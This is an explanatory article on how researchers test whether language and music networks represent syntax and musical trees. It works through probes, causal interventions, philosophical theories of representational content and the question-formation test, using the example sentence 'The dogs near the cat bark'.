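# How researchers decide what structure a neural network represents in language, music and other sequences

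## What does it mean to say that a network represents hierarchical structure?

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. Networks trained on sentences, melodies or strings of symbols receive them as sequences of elements. Linguists and music theorists usually describe the same material as a hierarchy. Words form phrases and phrases form clauses, some notes decorate others, and some chords lead to others. Researchers have asked since at least the early 1990s whether a network learns to represent such a hierarchy without being taught any grammar, and many papers report that it does. This claim can mean several things, which need different evidence. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what such a network computes and what these hierarchies look like.

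### Networks that predict the next element

Most of these networks learn from a single task. The most common kind of language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ and predicts the next one, wᵢ₊₁ (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the text and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and no one tells the network what a noun or a subject is at any step.

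The same method works for music, but the modeller must first choose the elements. Zuidema, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Formal models of Structure Building in Music, Language and Animal Song* that these can be notes, chords, intervals, durations or combinations of them, and that the choice affects what structure the model can have.

A network first turns each element of a sequence into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every position from the lists in the previous step. A hidden state is the list that one layer computes for one position. A six-word sentence passing through twelve layers yields seventy-two hidden states, each typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The numbers are unlabeled, and researchers disagree about how to describe the information they carry.

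The sentence "The dogs near the cat bark" will serve as an example throughout. At the position of "cat", a good language model should give "bark" a higher probability than "barks", because the subject is the plural "dogs". Recurrent networks and transformers make the information about "dogs" available at "cat" in different ways. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running state, applying the same learned weights at every step. Whatever it retains about "dogs" has to last through three updates, for "near", "the" and "cat". A transformer, the design behind virtually all modern language models, has no such state and uses self-attention instead. At each position, it computes an attention weight for each word up to that point and mixes the words' vectors in proportion to those weights. At "cat", it can give a large weight to "dogs" directly, however many words come between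 them.

A transformer contains many of these mechanisms, known as attention heads, and each can specialise in training. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. Self-attention by itself does not account for word order, so designers add a code for each word's position, which makes position available to the network from the start. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks have a built-in way to form phrases, so if one handles a sentence according to its tree structure, it acquired that ability in training.

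### Trees over a sentence

A constituency tree groups neighbouring elements into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. With brackets for the phrases, the example comes out like this:

```
[ [ [The dogs] [near [the cat]] ]  [bark] ]
```

In "the dogs near the cat bark", "the cat" is a phrase, "near the cat" is a larger one, and "the dogs near the cat" is the subject of the sentence. The words in "the cat bark" are also adjacent, but they don't form a phrase. In many theories, each phrase also has a head, the word that determines what sort of phrase it is and how it behaves. The head of "the dogs near the cat" is "dogs", which is why the verb is plural.

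A dependency tree links each word directly to the word it depends on, without grouping words into phrases. Zuidema and colleagues trace this kind of grammar to the linguist Lucien Tesnière, who described a sentence through connections between pairs of words.

```
bark
└── dogs
    ├── The
    └── cat
        ├── near
        └── the
```

The tree connects the six words with five edges. "Dogs" and "bark" are four positions apart in the sentence but only one edge apart in the tree. "Cat" and "bark" are two edges apart, because the path between them runs through "dogs", even though they are next to each other in the sentence. This difference makes the sentence useful, because a network that tracked only closeness in the sentence would treat "cat" and "bark" as the related pair. The count of two edges depends on a convention. The tree above attaches the preposition to its noun, as the widely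 used annotation scheme Universal Dependencies does. A linguist who instead puts "near" between "dogs" and "cat" will count three edges from "cat" to "bark".

The distance between two words in the row can grow while their distance in the tree stays the same. In "The dogs near the cat by the gate of the farm bark", "bark" comes ten positions after "dogs", but one edge still connects them in the tree. An n-gram model, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. A five-gram model can only just reach back to "dogs" in the short sentence. The long one needs an eleven-gram model, and no collection of text is large enough to give reliable counts for most sequences of eleven words. Noam Chomsky made a more general argument against n-grams in the 1950s, which was that no fixed n covers every case because English lets speakers put clauses inside clauses.

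### Trees over music

The best-known account of musical hierarchy is the generative theory of tonal music, which the composer Fred Lerdahl and the linguist Ray Jackendoff published in 1983. They wanted to describe what an experienced listener understands on hearing a piece in the Western tonal idiom. Katz and Pesetsky (2011), in *The Identity Thesis for Language and Music*, set out its four components:

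- Grouping divides a piece into motives, phrases and sections.
- Metre relates its events to a regular alternation of strong and weak beats on several levels.
- Time-span reduction ranks the pitches by structural importance, given their place in the grouping and the metre.
- Prolongational reduction ranks them by how they create and release harmonic and melodic tension.

Grouping and metre are different, though easily confused. London (2012) describes metre as an organisation that arises when we perceive periodic stimuli, and grouping as patterns of duration in the world. The two need not line up, since a phrase can begin just before a strong beat. *The capacity for music* (2006) therefore treats rhythm as an interaction between grouping and metre.

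Metre also groups bars into larger units. Jiang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Hierarchical Metrical Structure Beyond Measures*, describe a pop song whose first four full bars form two pairs, which together form one unit of four. They label each bar with the number of these larger units that begin there, which gives 2, 0, 1, 0.

A time-span tree is a tree over a melody in which less important notes hang from more important ones, level by level. The first bar of "Frère Jacques" is C–D–E–C, one note to a beat. Within so small a group it is the metre that fixes the spans, and so the bar splits into C–D and E–C. In the first half C is the head, since it has the stronger beat and belongs to the home chord. The second half is less clear. E has the stronger beat, but C is the keynote, and the theory has no strict rule for such a conflict, only preferences that an analyst must weigh. If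 the beat wins, the tree is this:

```
C (beat 1)
├── D (beat 2)
└── E (beat 3)
    └── C (beat 4)
```

Prolongational trees are also binary and headed, and often agree with the time-span tree for the same passage. The two differ where a rhythmic phrase ends but the harmony continues across the boundary. This difference is important to Katz and Pesetsky, who argue that prolongational trees are formally the same as the trees of linguistic syntax, that time-span trees correspond to the grouping and stress of spoken sentences, and that language and music differ only in their building blocks. Jackendoff himself draws a much more cautious conclusion about the resemblance.

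### One progression, two descriptions

Harmony gives the simplest case in which either a tree or a simpler structure could describe the same sequence. Musicians label chords with Roman numerals for the scale degree of the root, using uppercase for major chords and lowercase for minor ones. In C major, the progression I–ii–V–I is C major, D minor, G major, C major. This very common progression leaves the home chord and returns to it.

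Rohrmeier, in *The Syntax of Jazz Harmony*, proposes that chords form nested dependencies through preparation, in which one chord sets up the arrival of another, and prolongation, in which one chord extends another. On this view, V prepares the closing I, ii prepares V, and the opening and closing I belong to one extended home chord.

```
I (closing)
├── I (opening)     prolongation
└── V               preparation
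    └── ii          preparation
```

Three rewriting steps produce the progression: I becomes I I, the second I becomes V I, and V becomes ii V.

The other description is a table that counts which chord follows which.

| Current chord | Next is I | Next is ii | Next is V | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ii | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is an n-gram model with n = 2. Zuidema and colleagues observe that the table of usual root progressions in Walter Piston's harmony textbook can be read as a model of this kind. The table above allows I–ii–V–I, but because it has only one row for I, it cannot distinguish the opening chord from the closing one. If we start from I and turn the counts into probabilities, half of the pieces the model generates end after one chord, a quarter are I–ii–V–I, and an eighth go through ii–V–I twice. Two of the tree's three edges, from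 ii to V and from V to I, join neighbouring chords, so they also appear in the table. The tree adds the link between the two I chords and groups ii–V–I as one motion.

### Four claims

Suppose a researcher writes that a network trained on text represents the dependency tree of "The dogs near the cat bark", or that a network trained on jazz represents the tree of I–ii–V–I. The sentence may be making any of these claims:

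1. The network's output fits the tree.
2. The tree can be computed from the network's hidden states.
3. The network uses that information when it produces its output.
4. A tree is the best account of what the hidden states carry.

Whether a network's output fits the tree is a question about its behaviour. A network that prefers "bark" to "barks" does what the tree requires, but the rule "agree with the first noun", which needs no tree, gives the same result. The example excludes only agreement with the nearest noun. Better test sentences exclude more, and Millière reads the accumulated experiments as showing that modern language models are sensitive to hierarchical syntax beyond surface heuristics. This substantial finding is the strongest starting point for a rich reading of these networks, but he adds that such experiments generally do not support strong conclusions about how the networks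 represent the information internally.

To find out whether a tree can be computed from a network's hidden states, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from those states. If the hidden states preserve the words and their order, a sufficiently powerful program can compute the tree from them, just as a parser computes it from the printed sentence. An informative claim must therefore address how easily the tree can be computed, not just whether it can. Even then, as Millière notes, the network may not use the information the probe finds, or the probe may have learned to compute the structure from other cues.

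Whether a network uses the information in a hidden state is a causal question, so researchers test it by changing the state and observing the output. If they alter the states at "dogs" to carry "singular", and the network then switches from "bark" to "barks", it was using some information in those states. That information might be much less than a syntax tree. One bit recording whether the subject still waiting for its verb is singular or plural would be enough.

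The last claim is comparative, so a tree has to do better than the alternatives. Zuidema and colleagues give an example in which a machine without a tree also works. Imagine a bird with two kinds of song. One begins with A, continues with any number of Bs and ends with C; the other begins with D, continues with any number of Bs and ends with E. The opening determines the ending, however many Bs come between them. A tree can capture this dependency with an edge from A to C, but a machine can also capture it with two separate states for B, one reached from A and the other from D. The machine needs another copy of the middle for each further pair of linked elements, and when such pairs nest inside one another, the number of copies grows exponentially. The tree may therefore be the better description because it is more compact, but fitting the songs is not enough to make it better. Zuidema and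 colleagues make a similar point about grammars in general: showing that a grammar of some class can generate a set of sequences is not a valid argument that the system producing them belongs to that class.

Even before anyone trains a network, it is an open question whether harmony is better described by trees or by chord-to-chord transitions. The argument for trees is that harmony is recursive. A chord that prepares another can have its own preparation, and a piece can move into a new key, complete a progression there and return, much as a relative clause sits inside a sentence. A table of which chords follow which does not record the key to which the music has to return. *The Jazz Harmony Treebank* (Harasim, Finkensiep and colleagues, 2020) gives tree analyses of 150 jazz standards in terms of preparation and prolongation, so the tree description at least extends well beyond textbook examples.

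In *Review-Essay on Fred Lerdahl’s Composition and Cognition (University of California Press, 2019)*, the composer and theorist Tymoczko (2020) objects that he knows of no solid evidence that listeners hear the recursive structures Lerdahl postulates, that composers of the period thought about them, or that classical music cannot be described without them. In his account, composers fill out a few short templates, such as I–IV–V–I, by substituting or inserting closely related chords, which can produce I–vi–IV–ii–vii°–V–I. A chord's role in such a sequence can be understood from the probabilities of what follows it. This account still has structure, with chords on one level and scales on another, but no deep trees. It probably covers most movement from one chord to the next, but has more difficulty with the return to a distant home key. Tymoczko grants that composers almost universally made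 that return, but doubts that many listeners notice it.

### Over-attribution

Over-attribution is crediting a network with richer content than the evidence supports. The content of an internal state is what it represents, as distinct from the activations that carry it. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state one content rather than another. Over-attribution usually happens when researchers establish one of the four claims and report a stronger one. For example, they might train a probe that recovers trees and then write that the network parses. To avoid this, researchers can look for a lean description, an account of the network's states that uses less structure and fits the same evidence.

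Lean descriptions often rely on surface features, which are properties that can be computed without a tree, such as position, word identity or a count of pitches. In the bar from "Frère Jacques", if the beat decides which notes are most important, the importance of the four notes follows the pattern 2, 0, 1, 0, the same pattern that Jiang and colleagues give for four bars of a song. A network can produce this pattern by counting to four, so a probe that recovered this time-span tree might have found only the beat number. If the analyst had made the last C the head of its half, on harmonic grounds, counting would no longer be enough, and a successful probe would be stronger evidence that the network represents the tree.

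Jiang and colleagues also measured how well counting alone works in real songs. They trained a network to label metrical levels above the bar and compared it, on ten test songs, with a hypothetical baseline that can only group in twos but always does so as well as possible. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false boundaries. For pairs of bars, the baseline scored 0.94 and the network 0.98. Three levels higher, the baseline scored 0.42 and the network 0.68. Evidence of hierarchy from the lowest level alone would therefore hardly distinguish a network that follows the music from one that counts bars.

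Music theorists had a similar argument well before anyone applied it to networks. *Some Major Theoretical Problems Concerning the Concept of Hierarchy* (1983) compares several hierarchical analyses of the theme from Mozart's Piano Sonata K. 331 and ends by turning the melody's levels into a ranking of pitches on one level. A ranking shows which notes matter more but not which note each lesser one belongs to, so a probe that recovers only the ranking has not recovered a tree.

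A further difficulty in music is that the reference trees are themselves uncertain. Shapiro, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deriving Representative Structure from Music Corpora* that the generative theory is too imprecise to implement fully on a computer, so somebody has to make the remaining choices. Cartuyvels, Koslovsky and Moens (2025) write in *The Potential of Unsupervised Induction of Harmonic Syntax for Jazz* that models of harmonic trees either learn from costly expert annotations or build in theorists' existing beliefs about harmony. Linguists disagree about individual sentences too, but they can ask speakers whether "The dogs near the cat barks" is acceptable and get a fairly firm answer, while nobody has an equally firm test for whether the last C in "Frère Jacques" is subordinate to the E.

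## What gives an internal state one content and not another?

Even if everyone agrees on the syntax tree for "The dogs near the cat bark", and a probe recovers it from a network's hidden states, those states may not represent the tree, because one thing can carry information about another without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. It adds that a system can share a lot of information with a feature of its surroundings even if none of its states represents that feature.

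Machine learning researchers often call every hidden state a "representation", and in that sense the claim that a state is a representation needs no evidence. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word in a stronger sense. They have tried to work out what more than carrying information makes a state a representation, and what determines its content.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions that philosophers widely endorse into tests for language networks. A network's hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

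Suppose a researcher claims that a hidden state represents "dogs" as the subject of "bark". In a network that reads from left to right, the relevant state is the one at "cat", where the network must predict either "bark" or "barks". The network has not yet read the verb at that point, so strictly the state would represent "dogs" as the subject of whatever verb comes next.

Information requires something that varies. Take many sentences with two nouns before the verb, and let the property Z be which of the two is the subject. In "The dogs near the cat bark" it is the first, and in "Near the cat the dogs bark" it is the second. The hidden state h carries information about Z if knowing h reduces the uncertainty about Z:

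I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe names the subject with 90% confidence every time and is right nine times out of ten, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The states therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about the subject, and a better probe might extract more.

Harding points out that a single hidden state carries no information in this sense. The numbers at "cat" are informative only because they vary with the subject from sentence to sentence. She therefore takes the content's vehicle to be the whole pattern of states across the sentences of a task.

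To show that a network uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher reduces that information, leaves the rest of the state alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. An example from one of Harding's referees can be applied to the subject "dogs". Suppose the network prefers "bark" to "barks" by 99 to 1. If reducing the information makes the two verbs equally likely, the network was using it. If the network instead prefers "were" to "was" by 99 to 1, its output has changed, but it still distinguishes plural from singular, so the experiment isn't evidence that it used the information.

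Both halves of this test are difficult. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the state, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. A suitable probe is accurate, no larger than necessary, and perhaps linear. The change to the state must make every suitable probe's predictions about the subject less certain, while probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. No experiment can check every probe and every property, and Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

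One internal state can carry several contents, so removing one may also disturb another. Harding imagines a network that fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us", choosing between "waves" and "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the network no longer favours either verb. But if the same change also disrupted the network's parse of the sentence, the researcher can't tell which loss caused the result.

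Removing a network's information about which noun is the subject may also remove its information that a noun is plural. A sentence beginning "The dogs near the cats" helps separate these effects, because both nouns are plural and agreement doesn't depend on which one is the subject. If the network now gives more probability to "meow" and less to "bark", it has lost some information about which noun the verb belongs to. Losing only the information about number wouldn't explain that change.

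### A wrong tree and a noisy state

Suppose the network reads "The dogs near the cat" and predicts "barks". Its hidden states might carry this tree:

```
barks
└── cat
    ├── the
    └── dogs
        ├── The
        └── near
```

This is a complete tree, and it explains the mistake, because "cat" is singular. It shares three of its five edges with the correct tree if we ignore their direction. States with no definite tree could also yield three correct edges out of five, so this kind of score can't distinguish a mistaken tree from noise.

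Harding's framework can account for misrepresentation. A network misrepresents a property, such as the subject of a sentence, when its states in general carry information about that property but the later layers use a particular state as if the property had a false value. If the states carried no information about the subject in any sentence, the network would not represent the subject at all, even wrongly. Harding measures how much a single state conveys, relative to a probe, by how certain the probe is, whether or not it is right. By this measure, a state conveys as much when the probe gives 95% probability to "cat" as when it gives 95% to "dogs", but nothing definite when the probe gives 50% to each.

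She also proposes a repair test. The researcher moves the state until the probes read "dogs", again leaving other properties alone. If the network now prefers "bark", the misrepresented subject explains the error. If it still prefers "barks", the fault is probably in a later step that turns the subject into a verb form. Used alone, this test would count too many errors as misrepresentation, because moving a 50–50 state towards "dogs" would also help, so it has to be combined with the probe's certainty.

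If a network represents the wrong syntax tree, the mistake should also have consistent effects. A network that wrongly represents "cat" as the subject should tend to assign a higher probability to "meows" than to "barks", and later in the text to "it" than to "they". If the errors were just noise, there would be no reason to expect them to occur together.

A network may misrepresent its input because its earlier layers malfunctioned, or because they worked as usual on an unusual input. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, and a network that represents it as a noun is following a pattern that nearly always works. Some philosophers, including Karen Neander in her earlier work, deny that the second kind of case is misrepresentation.

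### How much should "represents" require?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are similar to Harding's but differ on two important points. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman considers the conditions jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

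Researchers disagree about whether a representation should be defined by a particular task. Harding defines it that way, partly to avoid asking whether a network's states mean anything independently of human interpreters. Yetman objects that representations defined this way explain too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. For tree structures, Yetman's broader requirement, that a representation be useful for many tasks, seems more useful. If a network represents "dogs" as the subject, the same information should help it choose the verb, choose a later pronoun and answer the question of who barked. If changing the state affects only the verb's ending, it is enough to describe the state as carrying "plural".

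The other disagreement is about error. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. For example, someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets.

The highway map, however, does misrepresent the side streets, so it is a representation that can be wrong. Harding requires only that error be possible, and she says that incorrect representations typically, but not always, harm performance. The maps do show that content can't be inferred from success alone. A network that always chose the wrong verb form might still represent the sentence's syntax tree correctly, but use it to select the opposite form.

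Yetman's conditions also allow representations to have very simple contents. One rival account holds that language models retrieve stored patterns approximately, by sorting inputs into buckets with shared features. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that has learned "kitten" and gives the same French word, "chaton", for the unfamiliar "kitty", because the two share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that this is still representation, since the buckets represent features of the input. But the features in this example are pairs of letters, so showing that a network has representations does not show that it represents grammar.

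In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and distinguish three levels of the concept. They stress that the levels suit different research and that the later ones are not more correct, so researchers who use a weaker concept are not necessarily making a mistake.

| Level | What a state needs | Example with the dogs |
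|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on the feature | The six words in order, from which a parser could compute the tree |
| Usable | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could easily read, or both | A hidden state from which a linear probe can name the subject |
| Used | It makes a causal difference to what the system does | A hidden state that changes the verb when a researcher alters it |

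Useful information can be in a format that the brain can't use directly. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before that information is easy to read. Information can also be easy to read but useless for the task at hand. A rat looking for food in a maze may have an easily readable record of the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the food.

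Baker and colleagues also explain why the first level leaves no room for error. A person wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right. Each position still produces a distinct visual state, so the person's visual states carry as much information about the object as before. We would naturally say that the person misrepresents where the object is, but measuring information alone cannot reveal the mistake.

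### Many properties vary together

Information alone also doesn't give a state one definite content. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. If information alone determined content, the cell would represent all three.

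Sentences have the same problem. The subject of an English verb is usually a noun, usually comes early and usually has no preposition in front of it. A state that varies with subjecthood will therefore vary with word class and position too. The table below shows which noun goes with "bark" under each of four simple descriptions.

| Sentence | Subject of "bark" | First noun | Nearest noun before "bark" | First noun without a preposition |
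|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark | dogs | dogs | dogs | dogs |
| The dogs near the cat bark | dogs | dogs | cat | dogs |
| Near the cat the dogs bark | dogs | cat | dogs | dogs |
| The girl says the dogs bark | dogs | girl | dogs | girl |

If a researcher has only sentences like the first, no probe result can favour one description over another. The other three sentences rule out every column except the subject. But a fifth description, the nearest noun without a preposition before it, still agrees with the subject in all four sentences. "The dogs that chased the cat bark" rules out this description, which would pick "cat". A sceptic can keep proposing lean descriptions, but each has to be more complicated than the last, and at some point the tree becomes the simpler description.

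In music, a single note can have several properties that an internal state might represent. The first C in "Frère Jacques" is the head of its time-span tree, and it is also the keynote, the note on the first beat and the lowest pitch in the bar. The third bar, E–F–G, separates the keynote from the first beat because it starts on E, but its first note is still its lowest.

More sentences or melodies can help researchers choose between descriptions of what an internal state represents only if the descriptions differ for some inputs. "Dogs" is the subject of "bark" in exactly those sentences where an edge joins the two words in the dependency tree, and where the phrase headed by "dogs" combines with the verb phrase in the constituency tree. No sentence can distinguish these contents, so researchers need other grounds for choosing between grammatical formalisms. Theories of content are more useful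 when the candidate contents differ for some inputs, because they add reasons for treating one correlation as the relevant one.

### Content from training

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), an early and influential attempt to answer this question, Fred Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content from the information it carries during a learning period, and can be false afterwards. Critics objected that nothing marks the end of an animal's learning period, and that a state which later responds to the wrong things would probably have responded to them during learning too, if they had turned up. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also locates the difficulty for Dretske in the learning period. A network's training usually has a definite end, which weakens the first objection. The second still applies, because a network trained only on sentences like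 "The dogs bark", where the subject is also the first noun, would have learned nothing to separate the two.

Teleosemantic theories base a state's content on its function, which is what evolution or learning selected it to do. These theories can assign different contents to the same state. A standard example is the state that makes a frog snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Theories that focus on how the frog's visual system produces the state give it the content "small, dark, moving thing". Theories that focus on what the rest of the frog does with the state give it the content "food", because only food explains why snapping helped the frog's ancestors.

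Nicholas Shea's version, varitel semantics, covers learning as well as evolution. In Harding's summary of Shea's 2018 account, a component represents something when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a task function, meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Language models fit this account fairly well, since training rewards them for a stated objective, predicting the next word.

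Suppose the subject is the first noun in 95% of a network's training sentences. A state that tracks either one would explain the network's success with verbs in those sentences, but a state that tracks the subject would also explain success in the other 5%. If the network does succeed in that 5%, and does so by using this state, the theory favours "subject" as the state's content. If it fails there, "first noun" explains everything the network gets right.

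If an internal state's content depends on the function it acquired in training, then in the right circumstances there is good support for saying that a state represents a verb's subject. Predicting verbs well requires keeping track of subjects, so training could have given a state that function. But training reinforces any cue that improves prediction, so the network could instead get most verbs right by combining simple cues, with no single state having the function of marking subjects.

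It is also not entirely clear what a network's states have been trained to do. Harding notes that developers usually train a language model on one objective and then tune it on others. Models also pick up tasks from examples in their instructions without any change to their parameters, and she thinks it is unclear whether this is the kind of learning that gives a state its function.

### Content from matching relations

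A different theory starts from the relations between states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a structural correspondence as a way of pairing internal states with external things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in one place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their activity preserves the layout of the places. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. In this example, cells being active together corresponds to places being close in space.

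This account suits trees because a tree is a set of relations. A network could have a state that marks "dogs" as a plural subject without representing any trees. To represent the tree in the structural sense, the network would need states for the six words whose relations match those among the words in the tree. For instance, the states for "dogs" and "bark" might be closer together than those for "cat" and "bark", as they are in the tree, even though "cat" is closer to "bark" in the sentence.

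A correspondence alone proves little, because if two sets have the same number of members, someone can always define a relation on the first that mirrors a relation on the second. The mathematician Max Newman raised a related worry about structure in 1928. Williams therefore follows the widespread view, which Shea shares, that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. In one formulation he quotes, success must depend on how closely the structures match. This suggests a graded test for the dogs example, in which the network should make more mistakes with verbs the more a researcher distorts the distances between the states.

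Williams warns that a network's internal states may match a structure without representing it. The match may be a coincidence, or it may arise only because both the states and the structure match a third structure. He describes a 2021 experiment in which Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produce somewhat similar activations in language models. The models might represent the colours, or they might only mirror how people use colour words, which mirrors the colours to some extent.

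Words that are farther apart in a sentence tend to be farther apart in its syntax tree, so states that reflect word order will partly match the tree. A fair test needs sentences in which the two distances differ, such as "The dogs near the cat bark", where "bark" is next to "cat" but closer to "dogs" in the tree.

Williams's larger question is whether a model trained only on text can represent anything outside text. This question mostly doesn't arise for syntax, because a syntax tree consists of relations between words that are already in the network's input. The same is largely true of the tree over a melody when a network is trained on written notes, but the question does arise for the tension a listener feels.

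One theory of content need not cover every internal state. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle (the states that carry content) in several formats. For example, a network might use one direction in its activations to mark whether the subject is singular or plural, and use the distances between words' activations to mirror the relations between those words. Researchers would need different evidence for each.

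### Is the claim too ambiguous to test?

In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that it is unclear what researchers mean when they say that a model represents linguistic structure. The claim is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others. To be informative, it needs a reading between the two, which he says is harder to find than one would expect.

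The claim that something represents a tree can be read loosely or strictly. On a loose reading, anything that carries information about a tree represents it, so even a printed sentence represents its own tree. On a strict reading, a representation of a tree must contain labelled nodes joined by lines, as in a linguist's diagram, so no list of numbers qualifies. Much of the dispute over language models could come from people using different readings.

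The strongest reply is that Harding and Yetman have already described the middle ground. On their accounts, "the network represents 'dogs' as the subject" means that a state carries this information and that the network relies on it in producing its output. Harding adds that the state must be able to be wrong. A printed sentence does not meet these conditions because no later system uses it. A network can meet them without containing anything that looks like a diagram. Psychologists who say that speakers represent grammar do not expect to find diagrams in the brain either. The claim about "dogs" can also turn out false, since a researcher might find the information but see no change in the output when it is removed.

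This reply works well for a single property such as subjecthood. It is less complete for a whole tree, because the researcher still has to choose the labels. A probe trained to find dependency edges measures only how well those edges fit, and a different set of relations might describe the network better. The same states could meet Harding's conditions for both sets of relations.

*What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) gives some evidence that this is a practical problem. Buder-Gröndahl studied BERT, a network released by Google in 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. His method builds a structure without labels from a grammar, by hiding words and measuring how this affects the network's states for other words. He compared the result with Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme behind the dependency tree for the dogs, and found several major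 discrepancies that had no counterpart in linguistic theory. He asks whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

However, the method measures how strongly words influence one another, and that influence need not come from syntax. "Dogs" makes "bark" more likely in almost any arrangement. The discrepancies may therefore come from associations in meaning, and BERT could still use something close to a dependency tree when it predicts a verb form. The discrepancies are stronger evidence against the claim that such a tree organises all of BERT's processing of a sentence than against the narrower claim that BERT tracks subjects.

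## Can behaviour alone show that a network follows a tree?

Researchers can study whether a network tracks subjects by giving it sentences and recording its output, without looking inside it. But ordinary training text already contains most common sentence patterns. A model trained on it might therefore score well on verb agreement, or on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired acceptable and unacceptable sentences, by learning many separate patterns. In the question-formation test, researchers avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on examples that fit two rules, then testing them on sentences where the rules disagree.

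### Two rules for making a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into the question "Does my walrus move?" by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, they must choose which one to move. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule is to move the auxiliary that comes first in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

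The two rules turn "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary after the full subject, "my walrus who doesn't sing", which gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

This example comes from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which trains networks on 100,000 examples. In half of them, the network must turn a statement into a question, and the subject never has a relative clause. In the other half, it must only copy a statement, and some of the subjects do have a relative clause. Training therefore includes statements with a relative clause on the subject, but never their question forms. The held-out set contains 10,000 sentences for which only the hierarchical rule gives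 the right answer. Researchers usually score just the first word of the network's question.

The test comes from an argument about children. Children consistently use the hierarchical rule, although they have probably heard few sentences that would teach it to them (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*). Noam Chomsky inferred from this that people have an inborn bias towards hierarchical syntax. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

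A network that follows the linear rule scores 100% on ordinary test sentences and 0% on the held-out ones, so the test separates the linear rule from the tree-based one. But other rules without a tree can also pass it. One moves the first auxiliary that does not come directly after "who" or "that". Another counts auxiliaries, moving the second if "who" or "that" comes before the first, and otherwise moving the first.

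| Sentence | Main auxiliary | First auxiliary | First not directly after "who" or "that" | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait | does | does | does | does |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | does | doesn't | does | does |
| My walrus that the dogs do chase does move | does | do | do | does |
| My walrus that the dogs that do wait don't chase does move | does | do | don't | don't |

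Only the last sentence, which has one relative clause inside another, rules out the counting rule. The dataset that Ahuja and colleagues describe has sentences with a relative clause on the subject, on the object or nowhere, and the counting rule handles all three. A defender of the rich reading can answer that no question in training required the second auxiliary, so a network would have had to form the counting rule for a case it had not seen. The hierarchical rule treats both kinds of sentence alike, so it needs no separate case. This is a good reason to think the hierarchical rule is more likely, but it depends on what is simple for a network, which we can't tell from the output.

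### Training length, objective and data

In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that ordinary recurrent networks did not learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples, but networks whose connections followed each sentence's correct syntax tree did. DuSell and Cotterell add that these tree-based networks received the tree for the output as well as the input, and that marking the phrases with brackets was not enough for standard designs. The success therefore shows what a network does with a tree that researchers supply. From the failures, we can tell which rule the other networks adopted after that training, but not whether they could have learned the hierarchical one.

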